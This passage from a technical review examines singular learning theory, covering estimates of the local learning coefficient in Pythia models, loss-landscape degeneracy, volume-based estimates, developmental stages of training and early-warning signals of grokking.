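Biases and normalisation layers add fewer than a million more exactly flat directions. For example, adding the same vector to every token's row of the unembedding shifts all scores equally, which does not change the softmax output. The total is between 13 and 14 million directions, less than 1.4% of the model's 1.01 billion parameters. These directions lower the largest possible λ from about 506 million to 499 million. They exist at every checkpoint, so they cannot explain any change during training.

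A broken symmetry can leave nearly flat directions. The slowest of Pythia's rotating coordinate pairs turns by only 0.27 radians over the full 2,048-token context. Mixing that pair slightly with the coordinates that do not rotate barely changes the dot products, so the loss should curve only weakly along such directions.

### Flat directions that training could add

With an activation function like ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, a feed-forward neuron can be exactly inactive on all the data. None of its weights affects the loss while it stays inactive. Each neuron in Pythia-1B has 4,097 parameters, so if the model used ReLU, 2,500 dead neurons, or 1.9% of the total, would make another 1% of its directions flat. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth function whose output for an input of −5 is about −0.0000014, so a "dead" neuron gives tiny curvatures that are not exactly zero.

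The product of two matrices can also have a lower rank than their shared inner width allows. Ferry and colleagues, who study such products in LoRA, restate a formula for the learning coefficient. For an m-by-d product that passes through an inner width r, where the true product has rank ρ,

λ = ½ min_s [(m+d)ρ − ρ² + s(m−ρ) + (d−ρ−s)(r−ρ−s)]

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of d and r, minus ρ. The formula assumes that every change in the product affects the output.

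For the value–output product of one Pythia-1B head, m and d are 2,048 and r is 256. At full rank, λ is 491,520, which is 32,768 below half the parameter count because of the 65,536 symmetry directions. If the head used only half its width (ρ = 128), the lowest λ would be 374,784, or 24% less. If many heads were like this, training would have added far more degeneracy than the symmetries guarantee.

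That reduction requires 128 singular values of exactly zero. If they are small but nonzero, λ is 491,520 again and the extra directions are only nearly flat. Ordinary gradient descent has no step that sets singular values to zero, so a trained head is more likely to have small nonzero ones.

A change in a layer's weights may not affect the network's output because of other parts of the network. Let h be the activation entering the layer and g the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. To first order, a weight change ΔW alters the network's output by the sum of the products of its entries with those of ghᵀ. If this sum is zero on every input, the change has no first-order effect. Ferry and colleagues collect the matrices ghᵀ into a covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the weight changes with no first-order effect. In their experiments,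 which included transformers, this matrix could be degenerate, but not along the low-rank changes that LoRA makes.

Counting dimensions shows how this is possible. A 768-by-768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, but the matrices of rank 16 or less form a set with only 24,320 dimensions. A typical subspace of invisible changes could include 95.9% of the dimensions without containing any nonzero matrix of rank 16 or less. A very degenerate layer can therefore be fully constrained along the low-rank directions that fine-tuning uses.

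### Whether the checkpoint is at a minimum

Real checkpoints have negative eigenvalues, so they are not minima of the loss. Ji and colleagues work out how this affects a sampler in the simplest case, where the loss is ½(u−b)² and the checkpoint is at u = 0. With the settings used for the Pythia estimates, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, their formula gives a negative λ̂ when the minimum is more than 0.13 from the checkpoint.

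Their own measurements avoid the problem by using the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, but this counts a direction as constrained even if the model could still improve along it. For the ordinary loss, the theory is only approximately justified at a real checkpoint.

### The curvature of 144 components

Ji and colleagues made the most direct test of whether a language model's loss departs from a quadratic. They divided Pythia-1B into 144 components, its 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, and measured each one at all 154 public checkpoints. For each measurement, they varied one component's parameters and kept the rest of the model fixed. They used 128 strings of nested brackets as inputs and averaged the KL divergence over the 5,475 positions where a closing bracket came next. They expressed displacements in units of the typical size of a weight in each matrix at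 the final checkpoint, so a displacement of 0.1 changes a weight by about a tenth of that size.

They also decided in advance what would count as a nearby model. Its predictions could differ from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, its loss by at most 0.1 nats, and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. No matrix could change by more than half the size of its typical weight.

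For 33 of the components, they tried 128 random directions, each with both signs, at eight distances. The table gives five of these.

| Typical displacement | Cases in which all 256 draws stayed in the region | Median difference from a quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

Where predictions are preserved, the loss along a random direction is almost perfectly quadratic. But a random direction mixes steep and flat directions, and the steep ones dominate the average, so the loss could still rise slowly along the flat ones.

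Ji and colleagues then estimated the Fisher spectrum of every component at every checkpoint, using four random probes and 32 Lanczos steps, and used it to calculate λ̂ for a quadratic loss. As the cutoff z = γ/(nβ) falls, λ̂ moves from half the sum of the eigenvalues divided by z towards half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The second column shows how far λ̂ has moved from the first quantity towards the second, taking the median over components at the final checkpoint. The third column applies these medians to a head whose eigenvalues sum to 0.1, a typical value.

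| Cutoff z | λ̂ as a fraction of the pure sum | λ̂ for the example head |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.87 | 4.3 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.58 | 29 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.28 | 140 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 540 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 2,150 |

As the cutoff z falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, λ̂ grows roughly as the 0.6 power of 1/z, or about fourfold for each tenfold reduction in z. It would level off if a head had a few thousand firmly constrained directions and all the others were flat. Ji and colleagues conclude that the spectrum has no gap. At the smallest cutoff in the table, λ̂ for the example head is only 0.2% of its maximum of about 1.05 million.

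The evidence against a plateau is stronger at the larger cutoffs. 32 Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a thousandth of the largest, by the h₁/m² rule. A separate calculation without Lanczos confirmed the estimates down to z = 10⁻⁴, with median differences of about 2% or less. Below that, the smallest Ritz value represents a large group of directions, including at least 102,464 in each head that are exactly flat by symmetry. Lanczos quadrature can only overestimate this sum in exact arithmetic, so the true count may grow more slowly than the reported one. At cutoffs of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, the growth accelerated to 6.7-fold and 8.4-fold per step, as expected if a single small Ritz value stood for most of the spectrum.

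### How much the quartic terms contribute

To detect directions where the loss grows like u⁴, Ji and colleagues measured the quartic part of the loss, which the spectrum doesn't include. If the average loss at distance r is Ar² + Br⁴, subtracting four times the loss at r/2 from the loss at r cancels the quadratic part and leaves ¾Br⁴. They also averaged over opposite directions to cancel the odd powers.

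They then repeated the test with exact draws from the localized posterior of the quadratic loss, which spreads furthest along flat directions. At z = 10⁻⁴, the terms beyond the quadratic changed λ̂ by a median of 0.032%, and by less than 0.33% in 90% of cases. The change would have been much larger if slowly rising directions dominated the local geometry at this scale.

These draws moved weights by only about 1% of their typical size, and the share of the quartic terms grows with the square of the displacement. In another set of runs, with displacements of 0.4, λ̂ for the third layer's feed-forward block at step 2,000 was 44% above its quadratic value. At that distance, draws for the feed-forward blocks had left the region where predictions are preserved.

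The result also does not show what happens in the limit that defines λ. A direction with loss cu⁴ adds ¼ to λ however small c is, but adds almost nothing to λ̂ until nβ is large enough. Ji and colleagues project that the quartic share would rise to 0.19% at z = 10⁻⁶. In practice, λ̂ in this region is a function of the Fisher spectrum, and quartic degeneracy has no visible effect on it.

### Why component spectra differ from whole-model spectra

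Growth proportional to (1/z)^0.6 corresponds to eigenvalues that fall with rank k as about k^−1.7. Meterez and colleagues found an exponent of 0.96 for a whole model. The two results do not conflict, because the measurements differ in almost every respect.

Predicting closing brackets constrains a model much less than predicting ordinary text, so many directions that matter for text will appear flat. Rescaling each matrix by its typical weight changes the size of every nonzero eigenvalue. Holding the other components fixed also changes the geometry, so a component can look degenerate in a way that the whole model is not. Ji and colleagues give the example of a loss (y + x²)², whose learning coefficient is ½. With y fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and the coefficient falls to ¼.

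Overlap between components has the opposite effect on a total. When all eight heads of the first layer varied together at the final checkpoint, λ̂ was 3.90, 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. The heads partly constrain the same predictions, so summing their separate estimates counts some constraints more than once.

The choice of units can reverse a trend. In units of the final weights, half the Fisher trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the third layer's feed-forward block fell from 2.80 at initialisation to 0.51 at the end of training. In units of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.125 to 0.51. λ̂ also depends on the choice of units, though the true λ does not.

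A component's curvature also depends heavily on the rest of the model. Ji and colleagues traced the sources of change in curvature by building hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint. They attributed 44% of the change in a component's trace to weights downstream of it, 35% to weights upstream, and only 21% to its own weights. Late in training, when the traces rose, the changes in a typical component's own weights alone would have lowered its trace.

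### Samplers that leave the region

Ji and colleagues' region also provides a check on whether SGLD measures local geometry. In the runs with γ = 100, where most estimates were negative, none of the 48 chains at any setting ended inside it. At nβ = 636 and the shorter of two step sizes, the typical KL divergence was 1.56 nats, 78 times the region's limit. Noise caused most of the movement. Ji and colleagues report the ratio of the loss gradient to the noise in each step for some settings, and at those settings it was below 0.5%.

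With γ raised to a million, all 48 chains stayed inside the region, and the weights moved by about 8% of their typical size. But the draws then effectively came from the prior, the Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint. Averaging the loss over such draws gives the sum of the eigenvalues instead of a count of constrained directions.

In principle, raising nβ along with γ solves this, because only their ratio sets the cutoff. Ji and colleagues tried it on seven components, using a sampler that accepts or rejects each step. They compared the actual loss with its quadratic approximation 630 times, and 405 of the comparisons passed the convergence checks. Many of the failures were at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, where the loss begins to affect the draws and λ̂ would start to count directions. At lower values, the draws still came mostly from the prior. In this model, the local sampling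 that converged has measured total curvature, and the counts at small cutoffs come from the spectrum.

### Whether the leading term outweighs curvature

For a regular model with a smooth prior, the complexity part of the free energy is approximately

½ Σ log(n h_i) = (d/2) log n + ½ Σ log h_i

plus a constant from the prior. The theory treats the first term on the right as leading because it grows with n, while the curvature term stays the same. But both are sums over all d directions, so curvature becomes negligible only when log n is much larger than the typical differences in log h_i.

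Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the logarithm of which is only 26.4. Dividing every eigenvalue by ten would lower the complexity by 2.3 for every two parameters, or 8.7% of the leading term. The flat directions that the architecture guarantees lower it by at most about 1.4% in total, roughly the same effect as reducing every eigenvalue by 30%.

Changes of this size occur during training. Ji and colleagues found that the Fisher trace of a typical component fell by a factor of 9.4 in fixed units, then rose again late in training. If every eigenvalue changed in proportion to the trace, the effect on complexity would be several times that of the guaranteed degeneracy. This comparison is rough because the trace depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, while complexity depends on all of them.

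Training could still have a larger effect through degeneracy than through curvature if it made at least a tenth of the directions exactly flat, but no measurement has established that it does. When the eigenvalues have a long tail and no gap, the number of directions that n samples can constrain keeps growing with n. Ji and colleagues observed growth down to z = 10⁻⁴, which shows that estimates at those cutoffs are still far from the asymptotic regime.

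### Direct estimates of volume

One can also estimate the volume of low-loss parameters directly, without the exponent. This volume depends on both degeneracy and curvature. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia-31M. They chose random directions from the checkpoint and searched along each for the distance r at which the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions reached a cutoff ε. The volume of the region within this cutoff is the average of rⁿ over all directions, multiplied by a known constant, where n is the number of parameters.

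Exactly flat directions can make that volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found such directions in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them had no effect. They therefore weighted the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network's weights. The result is the probability that a random initialisation would land in the region.

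For Pythia-31M and a cutoff of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits a standard number format uses to store each one. Either the estimate is far too low, or the initial distribution gives many trained weights very little probability, or both.

The volume estimate is probably too low, because rare, long directions contribute most of the average of rⁿ, and random sampling almost never finds them. If the eigenvalues followed the idealised law h₁/i, a typical sample would underestimate the volume by about 12 million orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by using Adam's running estimates of gradient size to favour flatter directions. This raised the estimate, but they do not know how close it is to the true volume.

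The estimated volume fell quickly at first and then smoothly as training went on. A smaller volume means specifying the model takes more information, so the fall agrees with the rising λ̂ of most Pythia models. The fall doesn't show whether there were fewer flat directions or the other directions became steeper.

By the volume law, the volume shrinks as ε^λ, so how it changes with the cutoff should distinguish exactly flat directions from a long tail of small curvature. Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent consistent with n/2, the value for a purely quadratic loss with no flat directions. They note that published LLC estimates are always lower, and suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence or from the Gaussian weighting.

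A simpler explanation is that the method would produce this slope for almost any locally quadratic loss. A random direction always has some component along the steep eigenvectors, so r grows as √ε and rⁿ as ε^(n/2), even if most eigenvalues are zero. The Gaussian weighting changes this only when r is very large.

They measured the KL divergence on 10,926 tokens of text, but Pythia's input layer has 50,304 rows, one for each possible token, so at least 39,378 rows went unused. Each row has 256 parameters, which means at least 10.1 million of the model's 30.5 million parameters had no effect on the result. The true exponent on these data is therefore at most 10.2 million, below the 15.2 million (n/2) of a regular model. The measured slope did not reflect this exact degeneracy in a third of the parameters, so it cannot count as evidence that a language model is regular.

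### Skalse's criticism

Even if degeneracy did dominate a network's complexity, that would not show that degenerate solutions are good ones. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, or perform well on data they have not seen. It shows that a Bayesian learner favours parameters with a low λ, but not that these parameters compute the right functions. Skalse argued that neural networks generalise because their map from parameters to functions favours simple functions, and real tasks tend to have simple solutions. Skalse also objected that the theory's main results concern Bayesian learning in the limit of infinite data.

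A small example supports the main objection. Suppose a model has one coefficient c between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error in c. If the model stores a number θ and computes c = θ², then λ is ¼ when the true value of c is 0 and ½ when it is 1. If it computes c = 1 − θ² instead, the two values of λ are swapped. Both versions can express the same functions, but degeneracy favours c = 0 in the first and c = 1 in the second.

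Supporters of the theory can answer that λ governs generalisation in one sense. If the model can represent the truth, its expected excess loss after n samples is about λ/n, so with a low λ it learns from fewer examples. But this doesn't explain why λ should be low for the tasks people care about. Urdshals and colleagues describe the distributions that get short codes as "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias". They therefore accept Skalse's premise that simplicity here is relative to the architecture, and the theory would need to explain separately why transformers suit language.

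Urdshals and colleagues say that the explanations are mature for Bayesian learning, while the corresponding observations for gradient descent remain empirical. Scherlis and Belrose cite a 2021 study by Chris Mingard, Skalse and colleagues as evidence that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler. They doubt that this holds exactly, because in a quadratic valley gradient descent moves parameters towards the bottom much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, and the result does not match the Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that training ends in different valleys with probabilities proportional to their volumes.

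Some of their evidence comes from an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally and another with an extra term that encouraged errors on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume by the end of training. Its estimated volume had been larger for much of the run, until around 30,000 steps, when the validation loss and the loss on the separate set also diverged strongly. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, at least in one small vision model. It does not favour degeneracy over small curvature as the explanation for a large volume, because a valley can be large if it has many flat directions or if it curves gently in every direction.

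## Finding stages of training from changes in degeneracy

Researchers in developmental interpretability mostly use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to find when a model's internal structure changes during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's aim as understanding training as a sequence of phase transitions, or rapid qualitative changes, that depend on the geometry of the loss. Researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, plot it against the training step, and look for plateaus and turns. They read a plateau as a pause between two periods of development, and a rise or fall as a sign that the model is building or simplifying its internal structure.

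### What the inference needs from the estimates

The theoretical argument for stages needs true values of λ. Watanabe's free energy, roughly nL + λ log n for a solution with loss L, gives the loss more weight as n grows. A Bayesian learner therefore switches from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one at the sample size n* where

n*/log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

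If the two solutions differ by 100 in λ and by 0.01 in loss, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples. If the true difference in λ is 100 million, it comes at about 263 billion. Estimates of λ for large language models may be a million times too small, and if so, they cannot be used to predict when the switch occurs.

An estimate of degeneracy can be wrong by any factor and still show the stages of training, as long as that factor stays roughly the same from one checkpoint to the next. It may not, because the sampler's errors change as the weights grow, the minibatch noise varies and the checkpoint approaches a minimum. Sharpness or the size of the weights might also show the stages just as well, since the curve only has to change direction at the right times and doesn't have to measure degeneracy.

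In small networks where theory gives the learning coefficient, the estimates are good enough for comparisons and fairly close to the theoretical values. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, studied networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons that add numbers modulo a prime. Their estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical values and rose linearly with the prime, as the theory predicts.

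### The stages of a small language model

The main evidence for the inference comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model of about 3 million parameters, with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks, on part of the Pile. They also trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters on an artificial regression task. They estimated the LLC throughout both runs and set the stage boundaries from the estimates alone:

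1. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates.
2. Compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because changes slow down as training goes on.
3. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or comes closest to zero and falls below a chosen tolerance.

The stages identified depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance, but once those are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgment. Hoogland and colleagues then searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched the stages.

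| Model | Training steps | LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | rises | learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | rises | starts using token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | falls | starts to form an induction circuit |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | rises | completes the circuit and predicts better from earlier context |
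| Regression | 0–1,000 | rises | learns to predict zero whatever the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | rises | learns from the examples in its context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | falls | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | falls | the same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |

In both models they found no significant changes in a fifth and final stage.

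An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token that followed it. One test passage, for example, contains the name Dursley, which is split into the tokens D, urs and ley. After the name has appeared once, the circuit helps the model complete it when D appears again.

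The boundary at step 900 has the clearest support. Around that step, the model's predictions came closest to the token-pair frequencies in the training text, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 nats above the minimum. Removing the position information barely changed the loss before the boundary but raised it afterward. The boundary at step 8,500 is less distinct. The previous-token heads strengthened on both sides of it, and the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to work together before step 6,500, though this did not yet show in the attention patterns or the outputs.

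As with the Pythia estimates, the sampler's settings limit how large the estimate can be. Hoogland and colleagues used an inverse temperature nβ of about 21.7, at which an estimate much above 185 would require sampled weights that predict worse than uniform guessing. By comparison, d/2 is about 1.5 million. An untrained model already predicts about as well as uniform guessing, so part of the rise in the first two stages may only reflect the falling loss.

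The dip between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is better evidence that the estimate reflects more than the model's own loss. The model was still improving, so the estimate would have risen if the loss of the draws had stayed the same. Hoogland and colleagues do not know what caused the dip, but suggest that it may involve interactions between attention heads.

Five training runs with different random seeds all went through the four main stages, and in three of them the final stage split further. If the runs were independent and equally likely to show the stages, five out of five would put that probability above about 55%, with 95% confidence. The estimates for all checkpoints used the same sequence of random noise, which makes the curve smoother. This helps when comparing neighbouring checkpoints, because their shared errors partly cancel, but it doesn't make any single estimate more accurate.

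### The stages of a regression model

In the regression task, each context contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear function, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The function changes from one context to the next and its coefficients average zero across contexts, so the best prediction without using the context is zero. The model first learned to predict zero, much as the language model first learned to predict from the current token alone.

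During the estimate's long fall after step 40,000, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. These weights rescale the dimensions of the model's internal state, so the output came to depend on only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because many parameters no longer affect the output.

The fall can happen even if no direction is exactly flat. The curvature of the loss with respect to an output weight is proportional to the square of the normalisation weight that feeds it, so shrinking the normalisation weight from 1 to 0.1 reduces the curvature a hundredfold, which can take it below the sampler's cutoff.

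Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC estimate kept rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose while the estimate fell. They attribute the difference to degeneracy that the Hessian measures don't detect.

A landscape with no degeneracy could produce the same divergence. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the sampler's cutoff is 1, which is roughly its value in this experiment. If one eigenvalue grows from 100 to 200 while fifty others shrink from 1 to 0.1, the trace rises from 150 to 205, but λ̂ falls from 13.0 to 2.8. Comparing λ̂ with the effective dimension at the same cutoff would be a fairer test.

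### Smooth curves in larger models

The estimates for most of the Pythia models rise smoothly, without the changes in direction seen in the 3-million-parameter model. Larger models might lack stages, their stages might blur together, or the measurements might miss them.

Pythia's training probably has some stages, because the model's behaviour changes in a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measures how well simple statistics explain the probabilities that models give to words. The influence of each word's overall frequency first grows sharply, then declines while the influence of five-word sequences grows, and finally both begin to settle. This resembles the first two stages of the small language model, though a regular order of changes need not produce plateaus in the LLC.

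The Pythia estimates begin at step 2,000, which is probably too late to capture some important changes. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks how the internal state of Pythia-1.4B moves from layer to layer, using 19 checkpoints. Two measures of this movement jump together between steps 256 and 512.

Induction heads may also form too early for the estimates to capture. In the models where they were first found, they formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research. At Pythia's 2 million tokens per step, that would be steps 1,250 to 2,500. The conversion is rough because the number of tokens predicts the timing of behavioural phases no better than the number of steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*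 (2025) links the timing of induction heads to batch size and properties of the data, but not to model size.

Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate abilities, each abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it learns them at different times. An LLC estimate for the whole model could average out transitions in the same way. They also cite the opposite case, in which many attention heads develop gradually and together produce a sudden improvement. A smooth curve for the whole model is therefore weak evidence about how its parts develop.

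Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models to change more gradually, with plateaus separating only large-scale changes, such as learning to use context. *You're measuring model complexity wrong*, a forum post promoting the LLC, likewise says that predicted transitions are easiest to confirm in simplified settings. These replies are reasonable, but they make the inference harder to test, because a smooth curve is no longer evidence against it. The sampler could also be causing the smoothness, since its estimate may largely follow the checkpoint's loss, which falls smoothly.

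Researchers could help decide between these explanations by estimating the LLC of one Pythia model from the start of training, using ordinary text and draws that stay near each checkpoint. If the LLC curve turned between steps 256 and 512, the published curves would be smooth partly because of where they begin.

### A test with twenty random seeds

An experiment posted on an internet forum in May 2026 tested the inference on a toy model of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This network has one hidden layer and must compress its inputs into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the expected transition, the effective rank of its weight matrix stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00.

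Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a clean plateau and jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a worse solution. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But features emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the estimate did not change measurably at that point.

The experimenter then made the inputs less sparse, so that the network kept exactly two features and went through no transition. The LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as in the original setting. The post concludes that drift in the estimate mostly reflects general changes during training and cannot by itself show that a circuit is forming.

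This is good evidence against treating any change in the estimate as a sign of new structure, but weaker evidence against using plateaus to find stages. Hoogland and colleagues placed boundaries where the curve levels off, and a large, steady drift might have no plateaus. A direct test would apply their procedure to the runs without a transition and count the false boundaries.

The two settings also differ in scale. If sparsity is the share of inputs equal to zero, as is usual in this model, the comparison was between features active 70% and 30% of the time. The more active features contribute about 2.3 times as much to the average loss and its curvature, which could explain much of the threefold difference in drift. The share of clean runs is also imprecise, because with five out of 20 the true share could be from 9% to 49%.

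In *Toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis tracked LLC estimates in the same kind of network across a wide range of sparsities, from both random and optimal starting points. Their runs could show whether the large drift appears in an independent experiment.

The direction of a change is also hard to interpret. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that the estimate falls as attention heads specialise in small models trained on algorithmic tasks, whereas it rose when the small language model completed its induction circuit. If new structure can move the estimate either way, a turn in the estimate shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the change.

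### Stages in reinforcement learning

Researchers could predict more from the theory for a reinforcement learning task. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended Watanabe's free energy formula from prediction to acting for reward. Regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own, replaces the loss. The proof covers an idealised Bayesian learner, under conditions that hold, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy. From this they predicted that ordinary training would move through plateaus, and that regret would fall and the LLC would rise at each transition.

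They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, 40% of episodes put the cheese in the top-left corner and the rest put it in a random cell. The agent typically learned three policies. It first moved up or left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The grid is small enough to compute the regret exactly. The researchers identified the phases from the agent's action probabilities rather than from the LLC estimates. This avoids one weakness of the transformer study, where they had to look for behaviour that fitted the stages.

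| Policy | Mean LLC estimate over 25 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| towards the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose rapidly at the transitions, as predicted. If the values in each phase were normally distributed, a single threshold near 198 would sort about 94% of runs correctly between the last two phases. The separation may be less clear under other settings, because Elliott and colleagues chose the ones that produced two transitions most often. Under some others, the agent skipped the middle policy.

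In every run, the estimate also declined gradually during the final phase while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network developing simpler representations of the same policy. If they are right, the estimate can detect changes that don't show up in behaviour, as researchers in developmental interpretability hope. But lower curvature or a change in the sampler's error could cause the same decline, and nobody has identified a simpler representation inside the network.

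The middle policy shows why stages could matter for safety. An agent whose training stopped there would do well when the cheese was in the corner, but would often go to the wrong place when it was elsewhere. In the theory, a learner can favor such a policy over the intended one because it is simpler, even if it has higher regret.

### Grokking and early warnings

Barez and colleagues object that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers have detected transitions after training and matched them to known events, but according to the survey, nobody had shown as of November 2026 that the estimate can predict a transition before it happens. Matches are easier to find afterwards, because a researcher can try many measures of behaviour and structure and report those that change near a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues' procedure also needs later checkpoints, because it smooths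 the whole LLC curve and can identify a plateau only after the curve has left it.

Hoogland and colleagues reply that the LLC can detect a change without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. The usual alternative is a progress measure, a number that tracks the formation of a particular mechanism. Researchers normally construct one after understanding the mechanism in a finished model, so these measures are retrospective too. Hoogland and colleagues also call their evidence preliminary and say future work should look for a causal link between degeneracy and structure. The reinforcement learning result partly addresses the objection, because the theory predicted the direction of the change, but the estimate did not forecast a particular transition.

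A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to perform well on new ones. Cullen and colleagues tracked this in 100 runs of a network that learned addition modulo 53. The LLC estimate, computed only from training data, peaked before accuracy on new examples jumped, then fell during the jump. The peak could therefore in principle serve as a warning of grokking. However, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of ordinary curvature, followed almost the same path until grokking ended, so it would have given the same warning.

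Cullen and colleagues interpret this as the network moving from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ, but their formulas do not yet predict that drop. For the network in the experiment, which has 1,024 hidden neurons, λ is at most 27,136 for the memorising solution (treating the hidden weights as fixed) and 80,896 for a typical generalising solution. The generalising solution would have the lower λ only if the trained network effectively used fewer than about 344 of its neurons. They allow for fewer effective neurons but do not count them.

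Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes the "commutator defect", which measures curvature rather than the LLC. To compute it, one takes a gradient step from a checkpoint on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, and repeats this from the same checkpoint in the opposite order. If each minibatch's gradient were the same at every point, the two end points would coincide. The defect is the distance between them divided by the product of the lengths of the two first steps.

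Xu counts a warning when the defect exceeds both ten times its initial level and a fixed floor. This rule uses only past measurements, so it could run during training. In small transformers, the warning came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that learned to translate commands into actions, and in all 15 that learned the nesting depth of brackets. Perturbations that increased the defect sped up grokking by about 32% on the command task and 50% on the bracket task. This is causal evidence, which the LLC studies lack.

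The warning does not show when grokking will occur. At slow learning rates, the warning came 3% to 10% of the way to grokking, so the remaining wait was 9 to 32 times as long as the time already elapsed. For the command task, Xu fits the lead time as 0.149 t^1.18, where t is the step at which grokking occurs. Using this formula requires already knowing t. Beyond about 39,000 steps, it also gives a lead time longer than t itself, which is impossible, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

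The warning also doesn't show whether a model will grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), an earlier study of modular arithmetic, found that the defect grows even in runs that never generalise.

Researchers can forecast new abilities without measuring loss geometry. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task so that the ability to do it appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A comparable test of the LLC would fix the sampler's settings and a warning rule beforehand, apply them while a model trains, and count missed transitions and false alarms.

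## Reading single components from local geometry

A learning coefficient for a whole model is a single number, so it can't show which part of the model has changed. Researchers have therefore measured the geometry of single attention heads and of the loss on particular kinds of text. They have used the results to sort heads by function, to study circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) and, more recently, to change what a model learns.

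### Refined learning coefficients

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, altered the definition of the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways. The weight-refined coefficient freezes every parameter outside one component. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings of that component's parameters whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's loss. The coefficient is the limit of

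log₂ [V(ε) / V(ε/2)]

as ε goes to zero. By the volume law, this limit is the exponent λ for that component. The data-refined coefficient has the same definition but uses the loss on different text, such as computer code. To estimate these coefficients, the sampler updates only the chosen component, or takes its minibatches from the other text, or both.

The definition assumes that no nearby setting of the component has a lower loss than the checkpoint. This assumption is especially doubtful for code, because training did not minimise the loss on code alone.

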